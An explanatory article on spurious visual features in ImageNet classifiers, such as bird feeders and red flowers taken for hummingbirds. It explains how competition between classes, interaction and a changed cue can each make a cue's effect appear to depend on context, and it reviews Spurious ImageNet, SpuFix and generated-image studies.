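# Whether a spurious visual feature is context-dependent: how the same cue changes its effect when its surroundings or style change

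## What a spurious feature is and three ways its effect can depend on context

An image classifier is a neural network trained on labelled photographs to assign each picture one class from a fixed list. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a photograph collection whose standard version has 1,000 classes, including "hummingbird". People often photograph hummingbirds at bird feeders. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found a feeder in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training pictures, and part of one in another 15%. Training rewards only correct labels, so it does not specifically teach the network to separate the bird from the feeder. The trained classifier may then label a photograph of a feeder "hummingbird" even when there is no bird in it.

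A feeder with this effect is a spurious feature because it accompanies the class without being part of it, and the model has learned to use it as evidence for the class. A decision rule that relies on such features is a shortcut, and it fails when they no longer accompany the class. The standard example, which Neuhaus and colleagues also cite, is a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from and did badly at other hospitals.

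The effect of a spurious feature can depend on its context. A feeder that leads a model to answer "hummingbird" in a garden may lead it to a different answer in a street market, or when the feeder is painted blue. Whether the feeder keeps its effect has to be tested, and the results are hard to interpret because a changed answer can have at least three different causes. The feeder is an example of a cue, which is any visible thing or property in an image that can change a model's answer, whether or not it is spurious.

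### From picture to logit to probability

A typical classifier works in two stages. A long stack of layers first turns the image x into a list of numbers, the features φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on. In the ResNet-50 network that Neuhaus and colleagues examine there are 2,048 of them. A final layer then gives every class a raw score, its logit, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

logit of "hummingbird" = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w₂₀₄₈φ₂₀₄₈(x) + b

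Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and each class has its own. The class with the highest logit becomes the label. To get probabilities, the classifier applies a formula called softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total over all classes:

probability of "hummingbird" = e^(hummingbird logit) / sum of e^(logit) over all classes

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to every logit changes none of them. If there are only two classes to consider, the formula for the hummingbird probability simplifies to 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the hummingbird logit minus the other class's logit. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of −1 gives 0.27.

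We can therefore measure a feeder's contribution by taking the hummingbird logit for an image with the feeder and subtracting the logit for the same image without it. This difference can vary from image to image, even though the final layer only adds up the features' contributions, because the earlier layers compute each feature from the whole image.

### Correlated, spurious, harmful

Neuhaus and colleagues concede that spurious features are difficult to define properly, but they give a workable definition in set notation. Let C be the set of all images that contain a hummingbird, and S the set of all images that contain a bird feeder. The feeder is a correlated feature of the class if C ∩ S (images with both) and S \ C (images with a feeder and no hummingbird) are both non-empty. Read literally, this condition is very weak, because one photograph of each kind would satisfy it, and a garden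 chair would probably qualify too. The accompanying explanation adds that the feature occurs frequently with the class, but its presence does not imply the class.

Correlation in this sense is a property of the images, while "spurious" and "harmful" describe how a classifier uses a feature. A correlated feature becomes spurious when the classifier learns it as a feature of the class. This may do no damage, as humans also use surroundings to become more confident in a guess. A spurious feature becomes harmful when it alone is enough to make the classifier predict the class, even though the image contains no object of that class.

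A spurious feature can cause two types of harm. In a spurious class extension, the classifier predicts "hummingbird" on S \ C, the images that contain the cue but no hummingbird. This may not lower accuracy on the usual test photographs, so it tends to go unnoticed until someone uses the classifier. A spurious shared feature occurs when another class, L, also has the cue. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more training pictures show them with fireboats, so the classifier predicts "fireboat" on S ∩ L, the images of fountains with a jet. One cue can cause both types of harm. ImageNet has a class "bee", yet classifiers predicted "hummingbird" for photographs of bees sitting on a hummingbird feeder.

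Other papers define spurious features differently. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) calls any visual pattern spurious if it is not essential to the class object, whether or not a model relies on it. In *Contextual Reliability* (2023), the same feature can be spurious in one context and legitimate in another.

When a feeder "alone is enough" for the classifier to predict the class, the set notation leaves open whether this holds on all of S \ C or only part of it. In the idealised diagram of a class extension, the classifier predicts the class on all of C ∪ S, including every feeder picture. Spurious ImageNet, the collection of real photographs that Neuhaus and colleagues built to test for harmful features, is necessarily a sample from S \ C, so a cue could trigger the class throughout that sample and still fail elsewhere in S \ C.

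### Moving the cue and repainting it

Two kinds of change could take a picture from one part of S to another. The context of a cue is everything in the image other than the cue: the scene, the other objects, the place in the frame where the cue sits. Its style is how the cue itself is rendered, in colour, texture or manner of depiction. Carrying a feeder from a garden to a market changes its context, and painting it blue where it hangs changes its style. (Usage varies. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, a set of generated dog pictures for testing classifiers, mention "style variable" as another name for the spurious attribute, which in their pictures is the background. In the terms used here, a background is context.)

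Repainting the feeder shows which of its properties the model responds to, perhaps only the red, while moving it shows whether an identical feeder affects the model as much in other surroundings. The two changes are harder to separate in real pictures, because a market's lamps, for example, also change the colour of whatever hangs under them.

### Competition

Suppose a feeder makes a classifier predict "hummingbird" in a garden but not in a market. The two scenes come from *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*, in which MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) prompted an image generator to show, in similar settings, a flower that classifiers mistake for a hummingbird. The worked example runs to the end of this section, and its numbers are invented.

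The hummingbird logit is 1 in both scenes without the feeder and 5 with it. In the garden, the highest competing logit is 3, perhaps for "greenhouse", so "hummingbird" leads by 2 and its two-class probability is 0.88. In the market, the highest competing logit is 6, perhaps for "grocery store", so "hummingbird" trails by 1, its probability is 0.27, and the label is "grocery store". (The other 998 classes would take a small share as well.) The feeder adds 4 to the hummingbird logit in both scenes, and the label differs because the competing logit is higher in the market.

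In practice, a rival class sometimes outscores the one that the spurious feature supports. MaungMaung and colleagues ran a classifier on photographs from Spurious ImageNet that were expected to be mistaken for hummingbirds, and it labeled some of them "sulphur butterfly". *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) likewise describes recognition as a competition between evidence from an object and evidence from its background, and reports that in one group of errors the correct class was usually a close second.

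Competition can make a cue's effect appear to depend on context when measured in probabilities, even if its effect on the logit is constant. Without the feeder, the probability of "hummingbird" is 0.12 in the garden and 0.01 in the market. Adding the feeder raises the logit by 4 in both scenes, but it raises the probability by 0.76 in the garden and by 0.26 in the market. This difference comes entirely from the curve that turns logits into probabilities. Statisticians know the effect from logistic regression, which uses the same curve. *Non-significant p-values?* (2018) illustrates how influences that are constant on the logit scale appear to depend on one another after conversion to probabilities.

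### Interaction

It may also be that the feeder really does contribute less in the market. Say it adds 4 to the hummingbird logit in the garden and only 0.5 in the market. The usual measure of this is a difference of differences:

[f(garden, feeder) − f(garden, no feeder)] − [f(market, feeder) − f(market, no feeder)]
= (5 − 1) − (1.5 − 1) = 4 − 0.5 = 3.5

Here f is the hummingbird logit. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) apply this formula to class logits in *How does this interaction affect me?* If the result is zero, the logit across the four images is the sum of a part that depends only on the scene and a part that depends only on the feeder. Any other result means the scene and the feeder interact. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) use the same definition in *H-Sets* and point out that most methods for explaining a classifier's answer score each part of an image separately, so they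 miss interactions.

A unit common in many networks, which passes on its input when it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, can produce the 3.5. Suppose the output of one such unit is added to the hummingbird logit, and a feeder contributes +4 to the unit's input, a garden 0 and a market −3.5. In the garden, adding the feeder raises the unit's output from 0 to 4. In the market, it raises the output from 0 to only 0.5, because the input is then 4 − 3.5.

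*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNets, a family of image classifiers in which a cue's effect mostly cannot depend on its context. A BagNet scores every small patch of an image separately and averages the scores, so a patch adds the same evidence whatever lies beyond its edges. Five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. If a cue fits inside a patch, distant parts of the scene can change its effect only through competition. Averaging patch scores still classifies images fairly well. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the right class was among a BagNet's top five answers 87.6% of the time.

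The same researchers then tested ordinary networks. They blanked out scattered image patches one at a time, then all together, and checked whether the separate drops in the logit predicted the joint drop. For VGG-16, a fairly old network, the separate drops largely predicted the joint drop when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. Patches interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks, so it is unsafe to assume that a cue always has the same effect in a modern classifier.

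*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) provides more recent evidence for the same conclusion. Many current classifiers also average at the end, so the image's logit is exactly the mean of local logits, one for each cell of a coarse grid. Unlike in a BagNet, each cell has by then absorbed information from elsewhere in the image. In two networks with self-attention, which lets patches exchange information, at least one background cell was assigned the object's class in about 90% of images. Covering the object reduced this to between 36% and 38%, so much of the information in those background cells had come from the object.

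Only gaps between logits affect the answer, so it also helps to compute the difference of differences on the gap between the hummingbird logit and a rival class's logit. If a market setting reduced the feeder's effect on every logit by the same amount, the hummingbird logit would show an interaction, but no probability would change.

### A changed cue

The difference may also come from a change in the feeder itself, since moving a feeder from one picture to another always alters something. An editor rescales it and leaves an edge, while an image generator draws a new feeder altogether. If the market's feeder came out small or blurred, it might add only 0.5 for that reason, in which case it would add only 0.5 in the garden too.

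Under the averaging that Karjauv describes, size alone could change a cue's effect. If a feeder covers eight cells of a 7-by-7 grid and raises the local hummingbird logit by 24.5 in each, averaging over all 49 cells adds 4 to the image's logit. If the same feeder fills only one cell, it adds 0.5. MaungMaung and colleagues suspected something of this general kind in their own experiment. They thought their flower might often have failed to trigger "hummingbird" in new scenes because they had retrained part of the image generator.

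An edit can also have an effect of its own that looks like an effect of context. In one photograph of a garden spider, Karjauv found that the classifier correctly assigned the patches around the animal to "spider web", but some of them switched to "garden spider" when a plain mask covered the spider. The mask seems to have caused the switch, rather than the web standing in for the missing spider. When Karjauv instead removed the spider with an image generator, the patches stayed "spider web". Adding the same mask to this spider-free image made patches switch to "garden spider" again. This is a single image, and the label for the whole picture never changed.

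### Why the label cannot tell them apart

A label shows only which logit is highest, so whether it changes is not a reliable measure of how large a feature's effect is. In the market, a feeder can add 4 to a logit without changing the label. In a scene where the highest rival logit is 1.2, a feeder that adds only 0.5 changes it.

We can also choose the invented numbers so that all three explanations produce the same observation. The garden picture is the same in each case, with "hummingbird" at 0.88. For interaction and for the changed cue, the best rival in the market picture now has a logit of 2.5 instead of 6.

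| Explanation | Hummingbird logit, market with feeder | Best rival in the market | Probability of "hummingbird" | Difference of differences | What the market's feeder would add in the garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 5 | 6 | 0.27 | 0 | 4 |
| Interaction | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.27 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Changed cue | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.27 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

In all three cases the label is "hummingbird" in the garden and something else in the market, so the labels alone don't show which case it is. The two probabilities help only if the feeder raises the probability of "hummingbird" against a given rival in the garden and lowers it against the same rival in the market. Competition cannot reverse the direction of the effect in this way, whereas a cue that merely stops working is a much more ambiguous finding. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (2026) makes the corresponding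 point about reversals in genetics, where an interaction that flips the sign of a gene's effect keeps doing so under any change of scale that preserves order.

We can use the four logits in the formula to tell competition from the other two explanations, but not to tell an interaction from a changed cue, because both give 3.5. To tell those two apart, we would have to put the feeder, exactly as it appears in the market, back in the garden and see whether it adds 4 or 0.5. Even then, the explanations may be mixed, with a slightly worse feeder in a scene that reduces its effect and also favours a rival.

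## Bird feeders and red flowers taken for hummingbirds in real photographs

Neuhaus and colleagues found the bird feeder while searching all 1,000 ImageNet classes for harmful spurious features. They split each class's logit into parts and looked for parts that came from something other than the class object. Then they collected real photographs that showed the spurious feature without the class object and ran several classifiers on them.

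### Splitting the logit

For an image x, Neuhaus and colleagues keep the 2,048 weighted features as a list, ψ(x). Each entry is the amount one feature adds to the hummingbird logit, which is the sum of all the entries plus a constant b.

Searching for spurious cues one feature at a time works poorly. There are only about two features per class, so some serve several classes. An earlier project, Salient ImageNet, examined the five most important features of each class. For hummingbirds, those five picked out much the same photographs and missed the feeder.

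Neuhaus and colleagues looked for combinations of features instead, using a standard method, principal component analysis (PCA). They computed ψ for every hummingbird training photograph and subtracted the average, ψ̄. PCA then finds the direction in which the photographs differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Some hummingbird photographs contain a feeder and most do not, so one of these directions may well correspond to the presence of a feeder.

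Each direction vₗ is itself a list of 2,048 numbers. The component's contribution to the logit is

αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × (vₗ · [ψ(x) − ψ̄])

The second factor measures how far the image lies from the average hummingbird photograph in direction vₗ, and the first converts that distance into logit units. Together the directions cover every possible deviation from the average, so the contributions add up exactly:

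hummingbird logit = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + α₂₀₄₈(x) + (sum of the entries of ψ̄) + b

The last two terms are the same for every image. If α₂ is 4, the hummingbird logit is 4 higher than it would be if the image were average in that direction. The baseline here is the average hummingbird photograph, and some of those photographs include feeders. So α₂ is not quite the feeder's effect as defined earlier, which compares an image with the same image minus the feeder.

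### From a grey image to 322 features

To see what a component responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues start from a plain grey image and change it in 200 small steps to raise αₗ, with a cap on the total change. With an ordinary network, the result looks like noise. They therefore use an adversarially robust ResNet-50, a network trained partly on images altered to mislead it, which produces recognisable shapes.

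Starting from a grey image, the procedure produced a feeder with no bird for the second hummingbird component. The robust network gave this image a hummingbird probability that rounds to 1.00. The component contributed 9.7 to the logit, compared with 7.5 in the training photograph where it was strongest. The feeder can therefore trigger the class with almost no scene around it, at least when the procedure has exaggerated it as far as the cap allows.

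For each class, they generated such an image for each of the 128 components with the most variance and kept the ten components whose images got the highest probability for the class. A machine learning researcher then looked at each component's image, the five training photographs with the highest αₗ, and heat maps of the regions responsible for those values. A component counted as spurious if its image mainly showed something other than the class object, all five photographs contained that thing, and the heat maps mostly highlighted areas outside the class object.

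This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours total, and produced 337 candidates. A second person checked them and dropped any they disagreed with, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes (230 classes in the 2023 conference version). Salient ImageNet had reported 630 features in 357 classes, but its looser criteria covered any spurious feature, not only harmful ones.

### Feeders, flowers and bees

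The grown images are artificial, so Neuhaus and colleagues searched for real ones. They sorted the nine million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by αₗ and examined the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept a photograph if it contained no class object and three ordinary classifiers gave the same wrong answer. This left 77 photographs for "hummingbird" and 179 for "freight car", where the cue is graffiti.

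Many of the 77 photographs showed red flowers and no feeder. OpenImages has few pictures of hummingbird feeders, so the researchers searched Flickr for more. Hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and the image generated from grey also has features of red flowers. The component that people labelled "bird feeder" may therefore respond to something red and petal-like that feeders and flowers share. The photographs can't confirm this, because nobody changed the colour of a feeder while keeping its shape.

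Neuhaus and colleagues report the component's contribution and the probability of "hummingbird" for each of ten feeder photographs. The contribution ranges from 2.9 to 5.9 and the probability from 0.78 to 0.94, but the photograph with the largest contribution has the lowest probability. Among three photographs of plants that the classifiers took for koalas, the plant component adds 3.1 to the koala logit in each, yet the probability of "koala" is 0.61 in one and 0.36 in the other two. The difference must come from other parts of the koala logit or from the logits of rival classes. The paper does not report the rival logits, so competition between classes is a plausible explanation but not an established one.

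Two of the ten feeder photographs are the ones with bees mentioned earlier, which were labeled "hummingbird" even though the bees were in plain view. Similarly, a photograph of a grasshopper among leaves was labeled "koala". These examples show that a cue can override a visible object, but they are too few to show how often this happens.

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, measured a similar effect in generated images. They used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of firemen with a peafowl, and checked them by hand. A classifier fine-tuned on ImageNet labelled every picture in the first set correctly. It labelled 5.3% of the second set "peafowl" and 93.4% "fire truck", though none of the pictures contained a truck. Other classifiers' accuracy on the same pictures varied widely, with AlexNet, from 2012, getting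 4.6% right and the much newer Swin-B 81.5%. Some of the lost accuracy may be due to the bird being smaller or differently posed beside firemen, but that would hardly explain why the wrong answer was nearly always "fire truck".

### Spurious ImageNet and its score

For Spurious ImageNet, Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 of their features, one per class, and collected 75 photographs for each. Again they started from the OpenImages photographs with the highest αₗ, but now only two of the four classifiers had to predict the class. Two people had to agree that the cue was present and the class object absent. They threw out photographs that looked too different from the usual examples of the cue. The collection therefore favours typical-looking cues in photographs that classifiers had already got wrong, and tends to overstate how often a cue misleads them.

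The score for each class is an AUC (area under the curve). For hummingbirds, it is the chance that the classifier gives a higher hummingbird probability to a random hummingbird photograph from ImageNet's test images than to a random feeder or flower photograph from Spurious ImageNet. With 50 test photographs and 75 cue photographs, there are 3,750 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.8 means that the classifier ranks 750 of them incorrectly. A classifier that ignored the cue should score close to 1. A score below 0.5 means that the classifier usually gives the cue photograph the higher probability. The robust ResNet-50 scored 0.33 for "bookshop", where the cue is a shop front, and 0.28 for "flagpole", where it is a US flag.

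The table gives the average over all 100 classes. Its last column shows the score after a repair called SpuFix, which the next part explains.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-101 | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
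| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| EVA-G/14 | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |
| BEiT-L, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 88.6% | 0.921 | 0.927 |

More accurate classifiers tend to score better, but not always. ResNet-101 is more accurate than the smaller ResNet-50 but does much worse here. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset that has a class for bird feeders, reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

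A classifier can have a high AUC for a class and still assign that class to images that contain only the cue. AUC only compares probabilities, so it can be high even if the classifier gives cue-only images just slightly lower probabilities than images of the real object. The ConvNeXt-L with the extra training has an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", yet it labels more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting "quill". For "puck", its AUC is 0.69, and it gives that label to all 75 photographs of ice hockey without a visible puck. The trigger rate, the share of cue-only images that a classifier assigns to the class, measures these errors directly.

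### SpuFix

Once the logit has been split into components, the repair is simple. SpuFix subtracts whatever the spurious components add:

repaired logit = original logit − sum of max(αₗ(x), 0) over the spurious components of the class

The correction subtracts a spurious component's contribution from the class logit only when that contribution is positive, and it needs no retraining or new labels. In one of the feeder photographs, the component contributed 5.7 to the hummingbird logit, and the probability of "hummingbird" was 0.94. Subtracting 5.7 divides the odds by e^5.7, or about 300, which lowers the probability to 0.05 if no other spurious component is active in that picture.

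SpuFix also works on classifiers other than the one used for the search. For each spurious component, Neuhaus and colleagues use the class's training photographs to find the direction in the new classifier's features that best follows αₗ. They then remove the positive part in that direction.

The robust network's AUC rose the most, from 0.33 to 0.93 for "bookshop" and from 0.28 to 0.82 for "flagpole", while its ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. Several of its new errors were on test pictures where the class object is not visible, so its earlier correct answers on those pictures had depended on the cue. Most other classifiers gained between 0.002 and 0.03 in AUC and lost almost no accuracy.

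SpuFix subtracts the cue's contribution as measured in each image, so no one needs to know in which scenes the cue is strong. But it can only subtract what the component captures. *Corner Cases* (2025), which tests classifiers on class objects of different sizes and in different positions, notes that less is known about how well such repairs work when these change.

### Other classifiers on the same photographs

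MaungMaung and colleagues ran four classifiers on the Spurious ImageNet photographs for six classes. The figures are trigger rates in percent. The two ordinary ResNet-50s have the same architecture but different trained weights.

| Class (cue) | ResNet-50, first weights | ResNet-50, second weights | Robust ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird (feeder, red flowers) | 60 | 37 | 93 | 33 |
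| Freight car (graffiti) | 73 | 89 | 99 | 83 |
| Fireboat (water jet) | 67 | 68 | 64 | 45 |
| Gondola (houses, river) | 49 | 73 | 99 | 51 |
| Flagpole (US flag) | 95 | 97 | 100 | 97 |
| Koala (plants, trees) | 48 | 51 | 48 | 39 |

The flag works on nearly every classifier, but the feeders and flowers do not. They trigger "hummingbird" in 70 of 75 photographs for the robust network and in 25 for ViT-B. The photographs are the same, so the difference must come from the classifiers. Some of it is probably due to selection, because the robust network ranked the photographs and supplied one of the four votes, while the other three classifiers in the table were not used in the selection.

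Training alone also makes a large difference. The second set of ResNet-50 weights is much less prone to the hummingbird error than the first but much more prone to the gondola error, so neither is more robust overall. Whether a cue works in a given scene therefore depends on the classifier.

The koala row is a little odd because the robust network labelled only 48% of these photographs "koala", even though they ranked near the top of millions on its plant component. For the rest, a strong contribution from the cue was not enough to make "koala" the predicted label, which fits the koala probabilities above.

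Vision-language models, a newer kind of model that answers questions about images in text, make the error less often on this collection, but their test is easier. They can answer no when asked whether an object is present, whereas an ImageNet classifier has to pick one of 1,000 labels, and "bird feeder" is not among them. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, asked three of these models whether the class object was in the picture. On Spurious ImageNet images with the cue, Qwen2-VL wrongly said yes 9.5% of the time, Llama 3.2 11.0% and LLaVA 12.5%. Without the cue, the rates were between 1.2% and 2.2%. In a related test on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the 2026 model Qwen3.5 wrongly said yes for 18.8% of images with a strong cue and 1.9% of images without it.

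### Why photographs cannot isolate the context

The feeder's effect carries over to photographs from outside the training set, so it does not depend on the particular gardens that the network saw in training. It is hard to conclude more about context, because two photographs of feeders differ not only in scene but also in the feeder's colour, size, angle and lighting, and in the other contents of the frame. When the component adds 5.9 in one and 2.9 in another, the scene may have weakened the cue, or the second feeder may just be smaller or less red. Calculating the difference of differences requires each picture both with and without the feeder, but each photograph provides only one of the two.

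In one small test, Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten photographs each of feeders, buildings by a canal and US flags, without using any classifier or component to choose them. The robust network classified six of the feeders as "hummingbird", eight of the buildings as "gondola" and seven of the flags as "flagpole". The corresponding rates on Spurious ImageNet are 93%, 99% and 100%. SpuFix cut the errors to three, four and none. Ten photographs per group are very few, but the main collection tends to leave out cases like the four feeders that were not classified as hummingbirds, and a study of context would need many more of them.

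Image editing can supply the missing version of a photograph. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars using the features of DINOv3, a large vision network from 2025. They used an image generator to change one visual property at a time and counted how often the classifier's answer flipped. Graffiti, which Neuhaus and colleagues had reported three years earlier, still affected the answer, and so did railway tracks, which nobody had reported before.

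The effect of the tracks seems to depend on how they appear in the picture. The cue was a central view down a track running into the distance, not just rails anywhere in the image, and the classifier called even an empty track of this kind a freight car. But the edits often rebuilt the whole scene instead of adding rails to it, so the two versions of a picture differed in much more than the cue. On real test photographs with tracks, the classifier misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars.

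## A red flower generated in new scenes and colours, and its style moved to a backpack

An image generator can draw a cue in any scene we ask for, whereas the scene in an existing photograph is fixed. MaungMaung and colleagues tried this with a red flower that classifiers mistake for a hummingbird. It was a small addition to a project that aimed to generate any number of images that fool several classifiers. Many photographs in Spurious ImageNet fool one classifier but not another, and searching the web for ones that fool several takes a long time.

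### Teaching the generator a flower

They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that guide each step. During training, the model learns to predict the noise added to compressed versions of pictures. Training minimizes the loss, which is the average squared error of these predictions.

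For each of six ImageNet classes, MaungMaung and colleagues chose six photographs from Spurious ImageNet that all four of the classifiers they later tested had misclassified. They then adapted DreamBooth, a method that trains an image generator to link a few pictures to a made-up word, here written V. The prompt "a photo of a V flower" should then produce the flower from the six photographs. Training on so few pictures could make the model lose the ability to generate other flowers, so DreamBooth adds a second loss, the prediction error on ordinary flowers that the original model generated.

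The standard method retrains only the part of the model that predicts noise. MaungMaung and colleagues retrained the text encoder as well, and added a third loss:

total loss = error on the six photographs + λ × error on ordinary pictures + κ × similarity

The weights λ and κ were both 1 in the main experiment. The similarity term compares a reference photograph with an ordinary generated picture. The robust ResNet-50 computes a vector of weighted features, ψ, for each image, and the term is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

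Training minimises the total loss, so a similarity term with a plus sign pushes the two lists apart. As printed, the loss pushes the V pictures away from ordinary flowers, and nothing in this term pulls them towards the six photographs. This matches the stated purpose of separating spurious pictures from ordinary ones, but it is a little odd, because the idea came from noticing that spurious pictures have similar features to one another. The formula also doesn't show how the term affects the generator, since both kinds of picture exist before training starts. Presumably the code applies it to pictures that the model reconstructs during training.

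### How often the generated images worked

After 800 training steps, the researchers generated 75 images per class, kept all of them and ran the four classifiers on them. The table gives the trigger rates in percent, with the change from the real photographs in parentheses.

| Class | ResNet-50, first weights | ResNet-50, second weights | Robust ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | 91 (+31) | 60 (+23) | 100 (+7) | 98 (+65) |
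| Freight car | 95 (+21) | 100 (+11) | 100 (+1) | 96 (+13) |
| Fireboat | 81 (+15) | 85 (+17) | 83 (+19) | 80 (+35) |
| Gondola | 100 (+51) | 100 (+27) | 100 (+1) | 100 (+49) |
| Flagpole | 100 (+5) | 99 (+1) | 99 (−1) | 99 (+1) |
| Koala | 52 (+4) | 56 (+5) | 67 (+19) | 79 (+40) |

The largest change is for hummingbirds on ViT-B, from 33% with real photographs to 98% with generated ones. The comparison favours the generated flowers, because their six models had already fooled all four classifiers, while the photographs in Spurious ImageNet only had to fool two of a partly different four.

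The six reference photographs are a fairer baseline, with a trigger rate of 100% by construction. The rate for the generated hummingbird images was 40 points lower on the second ResNet-50, and the rate for the koala images was 21 to 48 points lower, depending on the classifier. So redrawing a cue can weaken it even without a change of scene.

The ablation, in which the researchers added their changes one at a time, suggests that the similarity loss did little. Plain DreamBooth images triggered the class 69.1% of the time on average across classes and classifiers, the same as the real photographs. Training the text encoder raised this to 91.2%. Adding the similarity loss lowered it to 88.3% at κ = 1, the setting used for the table, and to 83.6% at κ = 0.5, but raised it to 93.8% at κ = 0.8. MaungMaung and colleagues conclude that the loss helps and recommend choosing κ separately for each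 class. But they report no repeated training runs, and a gain of 2.7 points at the best of three settings could easily be luck.

Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from retraining the text encoder, and they suspect that this retraining also spoiled the test of new scenes.

### On the beach, on Mount Fuji, in a garden, in a market

For that test, they prompted the retrained generator for the V flower in four places. For each prompt, the paper shows one picture that classifiers labelled "hummingbird" and one that they did not, so the place named in the prompt did not alone determine the label. The new background was blurred in the pictures that consistently fooled the classifiers. When the beach or the market was clearly visible, the picture fooled one classifier or none. The paper gives no counts, probabilities or logits for these pictures.

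Competition would explain this well, because ImageNet has classes called "seashore", "volcano" and "grocery store", and a sharp background gives a classifier more evidence for those classes than a blurred one does.

It is at least as plausible that the flower itself changed. Photographs with blurred backgrounds are often close-ups, in which the flower fills more of the frame, and size alone can change how much a cue adds to the logit. The retrained text encoder could also have altered the flower, because it learned from a handful of photographs, each with its own background. The generator may reproduce the flower and soft background of those photographs together, then depart from both when it follows the words "in a market". The flower would then work in blurred scenes and fail in sharp ones even if the scene had no influence on the classifier's response to it. For later work, MaungMaung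 and colleagues propose LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and so disturbs the original model less.

The blur itself might also be a cue. Photographers usually shoot hummingbirds with long lenses, which blur the background, so a classifier may have learned to associate a soft green background with the class. The flower and the scene might also interact, but the pictures give no reason to prefer this over the simpler explanations.

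The second ResNet-50 labelled only 60% of the 75 generated hummingbird images "hummingbird", so at least 40% of them failed to fool at least one of the four classifiers. We should therefore expect some inconsistent results among the pictures of flowers on beaches and in markets even if the scene makes no difference.

### A recoloured flower, a feeder and a backpack

In a separate test, the researchers changed the colour of a red flower that a classifier had labelled "hummingbird", and the label changed. The classifier also labelled a red bird feeder "hummingbird", but not a backpack to which they had transferred the red flower's style. They conclude that a spurious feature is "context-dependent and biased towards shape and style", though each result is again a single example.

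The colour result is the most convincing of the three. Recolouring changes the cue and, if the edit is clean, leaves the context alone, so the classifier was probably responding partly to red. This fits with the red petals that appeared when Neuhaus and colleagues generated an image starting from plain grey. Competition from other classes could also have contributed, because a yellow flower may look more like one of them. Comparing the hummingbird logit before and after the change would have shown how much of the effect was due to the colour.

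The feeder is less informative because a classifier can learn to use feeders of any colour as a cue, and the test did not include a feeder in another colour.

ImageNet has a "backpack" class but none for bird feeders or most flowers. For an image of a backpack with a red floral pattern, the classifier therefore has a correct class available, and that class probably scores high. The pattern might add as much to the hummingbird logit as the flower did and still not change the label. A visible object from another class does not always determine the label, as the bees on the feeder showed, but a backpack that fills the picture is harder to override than a bee.

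The colour and backpack results seem to show that the cue needs both a suitable shape and a suitable style, but labels alone cannot establish that the two interact. As an invented example, suppose that the hummingbird logit starts at 1, a flower's shape adds 2, the red style adds 3 on any object, and the highest rival logit is 5. The red flower reaches 6 and is labelled a hummingbird. A blue flower reaches 3 and a red-patterned backpack reaches 4, so neither gets that label, even though the effects of shape and style simply add up. To detect an interaction, we would need the hummingbird logits for a flower and a backpack, each in the red style and in another style.

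Such a strong effect of colour may be unusual. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) either removed the colour from ImageNet pictures or shuffled patches of them to destroy local shape, then measured how much accuracy each class kept. Local shape mattered more than colour in 94.2% of classes. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) argues that two such edits may remove different amounts of useful information, which could skew the comparison. The pictures also contained the class object, and a classifier could recognise a hummingbird by its shape but still respond to a flower mainly because it is red.

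The claim about style holds for this one flower, at least for colour. Colour is a property of the cue itself, so the claim about context depends entirely on the pictures of beaches, mountains, gardens and markets, and these do not show that the same flower has a different effect in a different scene.

### Later edits of colour and scene

A later test changed colour and kept the rest of the picture fixed. For *The Confusion is Real* (2026), researchers recoloured trees by hand in GIMP, an image editor, and ran a ResNet-50 on the results. When they turned the autumn leaves of three maples green, the predictions became "oak" for two and "willow" for the third. Giving autumn colours to two green maples corrected one prediction from "oak" to "maple" and raised the probability of "maple" for the other from 14.6% to 15.7%. We would expect all five changes if autumn colours count as evidence for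 maples. The results for oaks were less clear. The test shows that a colour edit can change the label without a new scene or newly drawn object, though leaf colour is part of the tree, so this is not quite the same as a cue that works when no object of the class is visible.

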